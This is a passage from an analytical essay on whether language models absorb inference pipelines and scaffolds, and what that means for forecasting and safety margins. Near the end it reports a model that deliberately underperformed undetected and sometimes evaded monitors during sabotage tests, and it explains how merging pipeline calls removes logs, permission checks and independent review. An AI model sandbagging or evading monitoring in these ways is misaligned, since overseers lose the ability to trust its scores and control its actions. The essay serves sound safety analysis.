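| After imitating a stronger model | 280 | – |
| After further reinforcement learning | 291 | 461 |

After imitation, one sample did slightly better than 200 samples from the original model. Reinforcement learning without imitation raised the single-sample score only from 130 to about 149 in 30 steps. The teacher was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, so most of the gain comes from that model's skill rather than from a pipeline. But in some of the 1.2 million training records, the teacher revised an earlier solution, which is also a step in the pipeline the developers later put around Nano-CC.

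The Codeforces results are the best evidence of learned search. OpenAI attributes the rise from GPT-4o's 808 to o1's 1673 to reinforcement learning on written reasoning. It hasn't disclosed whether the models share a base, so better pretraining may have contributed. Extra tokens alone probably don't explain the difference. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, on a set of competition-level mathematics problems, majority voting among answers from models without long reasoning didn't close the gap to DeepSeek-R1 even with the same total number of tokens, so the trained model was using its tokens better than independent sampling does. Voting still raised R1's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%, much as it had helped R1-Zero.

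For the IMO and ARC-AGI-2, the evidence shows only that a newer system did better. Sampling pipelines are especially easy to overtake because each extra point takes so many more samples. On AlphaCode's validation problems, the largest model with clustering solved 21.0% with 1,000 samples and 34.2% with a million. A model that scored 13 percentage points higher with 1,000 samples would therefore about match the million-sample result, whether or not it had learned to search.

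This effect appeared within the AlphaCode project itself. With improved training and prompting, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 12.4% of problems with 1,000 samples, while the unimproved version solved 10.4% with 10,000. Tree of Thoughts depended on its model even more. The same search solved 74% of puzzles with GPT-4 and 19% with GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 judged them, it solved 64%, but with the roles reversed it solved 31%. Most of the difference came from the quality of the proposed steps, and tree search is less necessary when a model proposes better ones.

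Leaked test data could produce the same pattern as any of these causes. Ficek and colleagues removed the 2025 olympiad problems from their own training data, but they could not do so for GLM-5.2, whose developers chose its data. Contests held after a model's training ended carry less risk of leakage, and a live run, such as the one at the 2026 olympiad, carries even less.

Hidden sampling is harder for an outsider to detect. Google DeepMind (2025) says that subscribers to its most expensive plan could use a lightweight version of Deep Think in the Gemini app. A user sends one prompt and gets one answer, so the product looks like a single call. A tester who records only the prompt and the answer would wrongly conclude that the model had internalised the pipeline, when the parallel attempts had moved to the company's servers. Testers could tell the difference if the company published the number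 of samples and total tokens.

### Which pipelines get counted

The table overrepresents pipelines that single models have matched, because developers announce when a new model beats a famous pipeline, but nobody announces that a pipeline is still ahead. Choosing famous pipelines adds to the bias, since most of them tackle tests that are easy to score automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on those tasks. The table omits AlphaEvolve because its discoveries are now published.

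Averaging only the pipelines that single models have matched understates the lag. For example, single models might have matched six of ten pipelines after an average of 10 months, with the other four still unmatched after 24 months. Counting those four at 24 months each raises the average from 10 months to 15.6, and the true average is higher because they are still unmatched. The median is more robust because, if all six matches came within 24 months, it lies between the fifth and sixth match times, however long the other four take.

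The opposite bias also exists, because people soon forget pipelines that never had much of a lead, and leaving them out makes the typical lag look longer. On 100 GSM8K problems, for example, Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's score only from 86% to 90%, and a slightly better model would have closed that gap almost at once. Nobody has a complete list of pipelines, so it's unclear which bias is larger. The lags in the table are therefore examples and can't be used to estimate an average.

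## Predicting which pipeline abilities the next model will have

To forecast whether the next model will match a pipeline, a tester can measure whether the task gives training something to work with. Six measurements, all possible before the next model exists, bear on this:

| Indicator | How to measure it | Transfer is more likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Bare success rate | Sample the model many times per problem without the pipeline | The rate is clearly above zero |
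| Pass@k curve | Compare scores at k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on | The curve keeps rising |
| Verifier | Find the cost per check and, by hand, the share of wrong answers it accepts | Checks are cheap and rarely wrong |
| Traces | Count the recorded successful runs and the different methods in them | There are many, and they vary |
| Sequential steps | Lengthen the task and see where accuracy drops | The steps fit in the output the model may write |
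| Outside information | Take away the tools and documents | The score survives |

### What the bare model can already do

Filtered self-training and reinforcement learning both require the model to sometimes produce a correct answer, so how much it learns from them depends partly on its unaided success rate. An ordinary test can't distinguish a success rate of zero from one in 10,000. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured rates this low by sampling each problem until one or two answers passed, up to about 100,000 times.

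They found that on some tasks the success rate P rises with the number of parameters N roughly as

P = exp(−c · N^−α),

where c and α depend on the task. Suppose a model succeeds 0.1% of the time and one four times as large succeeds 1% of the time. The formula then predicts about 4.6% after another fourfold increase and 13% after one more. A test with 20 problems and one sample each would probably show zero for both of the first two models and miss the trend.

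Hu and colleagues used smaller models to predict a 2.4-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score before training it, and their prediction was off by 0.05%. All the models in the series had the same design and kind of training data, which is rarely true of successive commercial models. Performance on some other tasks improved faster than their formula allows, so its forecasts for those tasks would have been too low.

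The pass@k curve also helps predict how reliable a model could become with training. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned many versions of the same models on different sets of worked solutions, then trained each version with GRPO. Ranking the versions by pass@1 before reinforcement learning gave a correlation of 0.69 to 0.78 with their final ranking, where 1 means the order is identical. Ranking them by pass@64 gave 0.92 to 0.98.

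Pass@1 was a worse guide because training many times on the same solutions, or only on the shortest ones, raised it without preparing the model for the next stage. The correlations come only from mathematics and from two models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters. A third model, Qwen3-4B, ended up with nearly the same score whichever solutions it had trained on. The experiment therefore supports using pass@64 to choose between versions of one model, which is easier than predicting the abilities of a new one.

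A low score at large k is a reason to expect less from reinforcement learning, but it doesn't rule out an ability, because researchers still disagree about whether training can add new solutions.

### What the task provides

A cheap verifier lets a developer turn the pipeline's output into training data without paying people to check it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* describes a system in which a model wrote coding puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and the model trained on the correct ones. The fine-tuning used about 0.04% of the compute of the original training and did not increase the compute needed for each answer. A verifier's error rate matters as much as its cost, because accepting wrong answers can raise the measured score without improving the model.

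Traces matter most if the next model will learn by imitation. They need to contain the work that led to the answer, and they should cover different methods. Counting them isn't enough, because Kang and colleagues found that short, easy examples raised scores quickly but often led to a worse model after reinforcement learning. An outside tester can count public traces but usually can't see how many a company has stored.

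The relevant measure of sequential steps is the length of the longest chain of calls that depend on one another. A pipeline that draws 3,000 independent samples of 2,000 tokens each has a chain of 2,000 tokens. If each of the 3,000 calls needs the previous result, the chain is 6 million tokens long, far more than a typical single answer, and errors accumulate along it. The forecast also depends on whether the next model is allowed to write out its steps, because the networks tested without written steps failed on much shorter chains.

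The clearest obstacle is a pipeline's reliance on information from outside the model. If the pipeline's score disappears when the tester removes its search tool, the next model will probably still need one.

### Two pipelines with the same score

Suppose two pipelines each draw 32 samples per task, have a perfect verifier, and succeed about 81% of the time. The first writes short programs. The bare model is right in 5% of its samples, so the chance that at least one of the 32 is right is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 0.81. The second answers questions about records that an archive received after the model's training ended. Each sample sends one search query, and 5% of the queries return the right record. Without the lookup, the model never answers correctly.

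On 1,000 programming problems, the pipeline produces about 1,600 correct programs, all written by the model. In reinforcement learning with groups of eight samples, about a third of the groups would contain a correct program. That gives training plenty to reinforce, so the next model will probably solve many such problems in a single call. It could even beat the pipeline's 81%. An average success rate of 5% per attempt leads to 81% only if the problems are about equally hard, which would mean the pipeline missed the rest by chance.

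The archive pipeline also produces about 1,600 correct answers, but each depends on a record the model has never seen. Training on them would teach the model those answers but would not help it with records that arrive next month. Without the search tool, the next model's predicted accuracy on new records is close to zero, however strong the model is. With the tool, it might internalise self-direction by learning to write better queries, and so need far fewer than 32 samples, though the archive would remain outside its weights.

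The two pipelines have the same score and the same number of samples, so only removing the lookup reveals the difference.

### Fine-tuning a copy as a direct test

A tester who can fine-tune the model doesn't have to rely on indicators alone. The most direct test is to train a copy on the pipeline's output and see what it keeps:

1. Set aside the test tasks before running anything. They should come from different sources, such as later contests or unfamiliar software projects.
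2. Run the pipeline on the training tasks and save the successful runs.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these runs. Fine-tune a control copy on the same number of correct answers that the bare model wrote in single calls.
4. Score the bare model, the pipeline and both copies on the test tasks, and state how many calls, tools and tokens each could use.
5. Report the retained gain and the full training cost, including the pipeline runs that failed.

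Suppose the bare model solves 20% of 500 test tasks, the pipeline 50%, the trained copy 41% and the control 29%. The trained copy's retained gain is 21/30, or 0.70. The control's is 9/30, or 0.30, even though it wasn't trained on the pipeline's output, so only 12 of the copy's 21 points of improvement depend on that output. Each score has a standard error of about two points, small enough to distinguish the copy from the control.

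Producing the data usually takes most of the computation. If the pipeline draws 32 samples of 3,000 tokens for each of 5,000 training tasks, it generates 480 million tokens. Keeping one successful sample for half of the tasks leaves 7.5 million tokens to train on. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as generating one, so two passes through this data take about as much as generating 45 million tokens. Reporting only the fine-tuning would leave out more than 90% of the computation.

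A high retained gain is strong evidence that a later model could retain as much, because an existing model already has. A low retained gain is weaker evidence that a later model couldn't retain more, since its developer might have more data, use reinforcement learning or start from a better model. Repeating the test with a quarter and then half of the data shows whether the distilled model was still improving when the data ran out.

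### How far ahead fine-tuning can predict

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning to predict when larger models would start to do better than guessing on a task. They described a model's general strength by its pretraining loss L, which measures how badly it predicts text. The score on the task follows

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

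where B is the score from guessing, A is the rate of improvement, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning on the task moves E to a higher loss, so weaker models begin to succeed. With D training examples, the threshold is approximately

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.

Researchers fine-tuned weak models on a task with different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the results, and extended it back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The extended curve predicts how strong a model must be to do the task without fine-tuning.

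They fitted the curve on saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the actual loss, which was their standard for success. When they fitted the curve only on weaker versions, the predictions for GSM8K and the knowledge test MMLU still worked for models with up to about four times as much training compute. On the other two tasks, the limit was about twice as much.

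*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) assumes that compute in the largest training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, if later models are trained in much the same way, a fourfold lead gives about 18 months of warning and a twofold lead about nine. Snell and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method works for models trained by distillation, which is one of the main ways a model absorbs a pipeline. They also doubt that it suits agents, which combine many skills.

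The Llama 2 models solved almost none of the programming problems in APPS, and the method predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters. This is the most ambitious of the forecasts, and it has not been tested. Testing it would require a much larger model trained on the same data. The experiments used ordinary training examples rather than pipeline outputs, so they support the general idea of the fine-tuning test but don't show that it can forecast pipeline transfer.

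### Predictable ceilings after post-training

A forecast can also start from what developers have achieved with similar models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for thousands of models after post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed. They fitted these estimates on models from one period and tested them on models from the next.

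On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. These included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test. The main exception was the hardest level of MATH, where newer models kept exceeding the old ceiling. The same pattern held when Zhang and colleagues tested about 2,400 more models, some released as late as March 2026.

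For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on hard MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. This difference fits the verifier and outside-information indicators, since mathematics answers are easy to check and much of MMLU-Pro depends on stored knowledge. But the study did not vary either property, so other differences between the tests could explain the gap.

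A ceiling can quickly become outdated when training methods improve. One curve, fitted to models from different dates, puts the MATH ceiling at 54% for models trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about that many operations, yet the estimated ceiling for the newest models of that size is 94%. A tester who relied on the curve would have ruled out an ability that well-trained models already had.

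None of these studies measured the indicators for a pipeline and then waited to see whether the next model could do without it. The bare success rate has worked as a predictor in a test on one larger model, and pass@64 has predicted the results of further training on existing models. The support for using verifiers, traces, sequential steps and outside information as indicators comes from theory and from cases whose outcomes were already known. A proper test would record a probability for each of perhaps 50 pipelines before a new model came out, then compare these forecasts with the new model's single-call scores.

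### Converting a pipeline's gain into training compute

If the next model is simply stronger, the useful question is how much stronger it must be to match the pipeline. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* answers this with the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the pipeline.
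2. Measure the score of the same model with the pipeline.
3. Estimate the compute C′ needed to train a model that reaches the higher score alone.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model scores 40% alone and 55% in a pipeline, and a model trained with five times the compute would score 55% alone, the gain is 5. Most of the methods in the 2023 review had gains above 5, and some above 20:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
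|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches a tree | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | No increase |

If compute doubles every nine months, a gain of 10 corresponds to about 30 months of growth. Single models have matched several pipelines much sooner than that, probably because developers also improved their data and training methods. The conversion is therefore better for comparing pipelines than for predicting dates.

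The figures are also rough. The reviewers ran no experiments and often had to infer a minimum from published scores. They gave LATS "over 10" because GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt, and they estimated that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train. The measure has no meaningful value when the bare model can't do the task at all, as with the archive questions.

### How much scaffolds still matter

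In recent comparisons, the choice of scaffold has had large effects even with strong models. In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs the same model in different scaffolds. In some cases, a scaffold built for the task was as accurate as a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. On GAIA, switching scaffolds helped some models and harmed others. On a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialised scaffold helped consistently.

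These ratios depend on the general-purpose scaffold that serves as the baseline, and a worse baseline would have made the other scaffolds look better. Some specialised scaffolds may also fit their benchmark too closely to work elsewhere.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) describes a more controlled trial, run in June with hypotheses registered in advance. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds: a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, a planner followed by an executor, and a design with separate planning, acting and rating roles. Changing the scaffold made the largest difference for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where its accuracy ranged from 56% to 84%.

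Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, this was true only for the easier questions:

| Model, from weakest to strongest | Gap between best and worst scaffold, easier questions | Gap, harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

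These figures exclude runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as wrong reduces the gap for Opus on the harder questions to 14 points. GPT-5.5 was much less sensitive, with gaps of 4 and 6 points.

The trial is limited evidence about internalisation for two reasons. The simple loop had different tools from the other scaffolds, so its low scores may not be due to the loop itself. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which is where a trained model would do its own planning and checking. The gaps might be smaller with extended reasoning on.

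Scaffolds also change between model releases. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) kept the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold on 50 software tasks. Quality fluctuated from release to release, so a tester who lets the scaffold update between two model tests can mistake its effect for the new model's. (With 50 tasks, a single score has a standard error of up to seven points, so small differences could be noise.)

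### Will better models make scaffolds unnecessary?

Gundlach and colleagues think scaffolds are more likely to stay important, or become more so, than to fade as models improve. Developers can build new scaffolds around each new model, and may train the two together. They suspect that joint training explains why Claude models do so well in Anthropic's own Claude Code, though their data can't confirm it. The opposing view is that scaffolds are temporary aids for weak models. On this view, a stronger model plans and checks without being told to, as o3 did at the programming olympiad, and might write whatever tools it needs during the task.

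Much of the disagreement disappears once the task and the scaffold are specified. A given scaffold tends to help less on a given task as models improve, because a model that already solves 95% of the problems can gain at most five percentage points. Claude's results on GAIA's easier questions fit this pattern. Scaffolds have more room to help on tasks at the limit of what a new model can do, and the programming systems that won olympiad medals in 2026 still gained a great deal from repeated sampling and feedback.

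The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues show why the distinction matters. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold that used it. From the earlier trend, they predicted that by January 2026 the best models would score 54% in the simple scaffold and 87% in the best ones. By that forecast, new models in the simple scaffold would still score below Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its best scaffold a year later. They warned that the forecast might be too low because it left out the growing use of long reasoning, which is also the main way models have come to do work that scaffolds used to do. They checked the method against past results on question-answering and reasoning tests, not agent tasks, so those checks don't show whether it can predict when models in a simple scaffold will catch up.

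## Safety margins, repeat tests and the loss of visible steps

Suppose a developer tests a model on dangerous tasks, finds that it fails almost all of them, and releases it with few restrictions. That decision can become outdated even if the test was sound. Someone may fine-tune the same model on successful pipeline runs until it does the tasks in a single call. Or the developer may release a successor that can do the tasks without the pipeline, after checking it only lightly because the previous model was safe.

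Including the pipeline in the original test gives more warning, but that result can become outdated too. In the earlier example, the trained model cost a fortieth as much per task as the pipeline. Training can therefore give an ability to people who couldn't afford the pipeline, even if the success rate stays the same. People can also build a new pipeline around the trained model, and the new pipeline may do better than either system did in the test.

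### Hosted models and released weights

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and customers see only its output. The developer can retest the model when a new technique appears, limit calls, refuse certain requests, block customers from fine-tuning it or withdraw it. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls. Anyone with a copy can train it on pipeline output, and publishing a safer version doesn't remove existing copies of the old one.

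The decision to release weights therefore has to allow for every improvement people might make while the model is still in use, whereas a decision to host a model only has to hold until the next test. Developers can also delay a release. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

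Keeping a model hosted may not delay open access to similar abilities for long, though. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. The lag for a particular dangerous ability could be quite different.

### A safety margin in numbers

Take some invented numbers. A developer treats 60% on a test of dangerous tasks as the danger threshold. The model solves 30% alone and 50% in the best available pipeline, so both scores are below the threshold. The developer expects a copy trained on the pipeline's output to have a retained gain of 0.7, which would bring it to 44% in a single call. If the same pipeline then adds another 20 points to the trained copy, the score reaches 64%. In symbols,

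forecast = pipeline score + retained gain × (pipeline score − bare score).

The last term is the safety margin, which is 14 points here. With that margin, the developer should act once the pipeline scores 46%, and the pipeline already scores 50%.

The release period matters because training takes time. Suppose outsiders would need eight months to collect the runs, train a copy and adapt the pipeline. People would probably use released weights for two years, but a hosted model could face another test after six months. The next table changes one number at a time:

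| Change | Highest expected score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | Don't release the weights |
| Danger threshold of 70%, not 60% | 64% | Release |
| Bare score of 40%, not 30% | 57% | Release |
| Pipeline score of 45%, not 50% | 55.5% | Release |
| Retained gain of 0.3, not 0.7 | 56% | Release |
| Hosted for six months, not released for two years | 50% until the next test | Host, then retest |

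A higher bare score lowers the forecast because the pipeline's score stays at 50%, so training has less improvement to transfer. The formula also assumes that the pipeline helps the trained copy as much as it helped the original. If the pipeline added only 10 points to the trained copy's score, the total would be 54% and the developer could release the weights. Training a copy, as described in the previous section, is the most direct way to measure how much the pipeline adds.

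The repeat test of the hosted model also needs a trained copy. If the developer reran only the old pipeline after six months, the score would still be 50%. The developer would probably approve another six months, and the score could pass the threshold two months later.

If the transfer never happens, a safety margin deprives users of benefits without preventing any harm. Suppose withholding the weights costs users $20 million in lost benefits, and there is a 25% chance that somebody will carry out the training. Withholding is then worthwhile only if the training would cause more than $80 million of harm on average. If the harm could be catastrophic, a much smaller chance could justify the same loss.

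### What the safety frameworks require

Several large AI companies publish frameworks that describe how they test for severe dangers and what safeguards they will use. Early versions set fixed points for retesting. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models whenever effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation, so tripling both the computation and the efficiency of the algorithms increases it ninefold.

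Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. The six-month rule also applied to existing models, so it allowed for a model becoming more dangerous without a new training run by Anthropic. It used calendar time because Anthropic had no way to measure how much the methods had improved. Anthropic also had to assess whether the model could reach a danger threshold without "surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Distilling a pipeline is now common, so it would probably not count as a surprising advance.

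Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped these triggers. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in its current form in July, the company publishes a risk report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new scaffold around an old model would not clearly trigger a separate analysis, but the next regular report should cover that model. In the policy's main sections, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate risks but does not specify scaffolds, elicitation methods or a numerical margin.

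Anthropic's experience shows why fixed rules are hard to follow. In a 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting, although it considered a serious underestimate unlikely. It had also extended the time between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. An earlier version of the policy required a sixfold buffer in effective compute, but Anthropic said its methods could not confidently predict such a buffer.

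OpenAI deals with the same uncertainty by treating a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It plans to run cheap automated tests often and more thorough ones less often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lists research categories, such as long-range autonomy, where the company is still developing elicitation methods. Testers who treat a result as a lower bound know that it probably understates the model's ability, but they don't know how large a margin to add.

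An assessment can also change quickly. OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a few days of new results, along with expert assessments, had led it to conclude that it could no longer rule out the highest level of cyber risk for Astra. A test every six months could easily miss such a change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly with scale.

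Google DeepMind builds a margin into what it calls early-warning evaluations. Its alert threshold, much like the 46% in the example, is set low enough to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next test. The company also aims to give the model suitable scaffolding, so that the tests cover systems people are likely to build with it. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or change the alert threshold. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was published in April 2026. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes it as an improvement overall but criticizes its continued reliance on the company's internal judgment.

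The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that developers must carry out a full risk assessment before release and lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, including after release. The safety margin must account for gaps and limitations in the evaluations, and leaving a known pipeline out of a test would be one such gap. The European Commission also accepts, in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), that scaffolding can turn a model below the state of the art into a systemic risk.

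Developers may use other means to comply with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. The companies' own frameworks depend much more on trust. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes the new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI would also rather a company be honest about what it can do than make promises it won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

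### When separate calls become one

A pipeline that repairs software might use one call to plan the change, without access to the files, and another to edit them. A different model then reviews the edit before the program running the pipeline publishes it. That program logs every message, gives each call only the permissions it needs, and stops if the reviewer objects.

If a developer trains one model to do all three jobs in a single call, the program no longer has a message between planner and editor to log. If the developer grants permissions once per call, the model can edit files while it is still planning. The review also comes from the same weights that made the edit, so it may repeat the same mistake.

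How much an overseer can see depends on how much of the pipeline the model has internalised. When the model still calls outside tools, its commands pass through code that can log or refuse them, but when it answers directly, the overseer can check only the answer.

Developers can rebuild many of the old controls. They can require approval for each risky command, grant permissions one command at a time, and have a different model check the result. These measures take extra time and calls, so distillation saves less. A single check at the end is also less likely to catch a problem than several along the way. Suppose a problem is visible in three separate steps and a checker has a 40% chance of catching it in each. If the chances are independent, checking all three steps catches it 78% of the time. Real checks tend to miss the same problems, so the difference would be smaller.

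Reading the model's written reasoning is a partial substitute for the lost logs, but it may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when GPT-6 Astra launched in September, reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. Undetected underperformance also affects safety margins, because a deliberately low score would make the model look further from the threshold than it is.

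These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. If the flags depended on reading Astra's reasoning, though, part of that drop could reflect weaker monitoring.

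OpenAI responded by monitoring all of Astra's tool use in its external deployment, as it already did internally. It also isolates the model more strictly during development and requires an alignment evaluation before internal use. OpenAI says the findings show that developers need ways to audit models without relying on written reasoning.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more calculation before it writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitoring. In its overview, OpenAI does not attribute the decline to training on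 pipeline output, so Astra is evidence about hidden reasoning in general.

A single model does have advantages for testers. In a pipeline with five components, ten pairs could interact badly, and changing any component may require a new test of the whole system. A single model also uses fewer calls per run, so testers can repeat the test more often. With 3,000 calls, they can run a single-call model 3,000 times but an 85-call pipeline only about 35 times. If a fault appears in one run out of 1,000 in each system, they have about a 95% chance of seeing it in the single model and a 3% chance in the pipeline. A pipeline makes it easier to find which step caused a fault, but testers have to see the fault first.

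### Copying a hosted system through its outputs

Keeping the weights on a company's servers doesn't stop outsiders from training on what the model writes. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, violating its terms of service and regional restrictions.

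AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks down Anthropic's figures:

| Developer | Exchanges | Reported targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, including chains of thought |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning in agents, tool use and coding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and coordinating tools |

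Earlier systems got many of these skills from a scaffold. Someone copying a model can learn from its scaffold without seeing it. If a company samples many answers on its servers and returns the best one, a student model trained on those answers is learning from a pipeline. The student doesn't acquire the account checks, request filters and call limits that surround the hosted model.

The figures come from Anthropic, which holds the account records. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the other companies' models improved. Even the smallest reported number could teach a narrow skill, since the chatbot judge described earlier learned from fewer than 40,000 judgments. Broader abilities may require much more data, and any improvement could have come from a developer's other training.

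The line between copying and normal practice is also unclear. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and says AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to the fraudulent accounts and to competitors extracting Claude's abilities without permission. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the accusation as part of a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

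A company can make copying harder by hiding the model's written reasoning from customers. In the System 2 distillation experiments, final answers alone were enough to train a good judge but not to teach mathematics, so hiding the reasoning would probably protect some abilities better than others. Outside testers would also be unable to read the reasoning unless the company gave them separate access.
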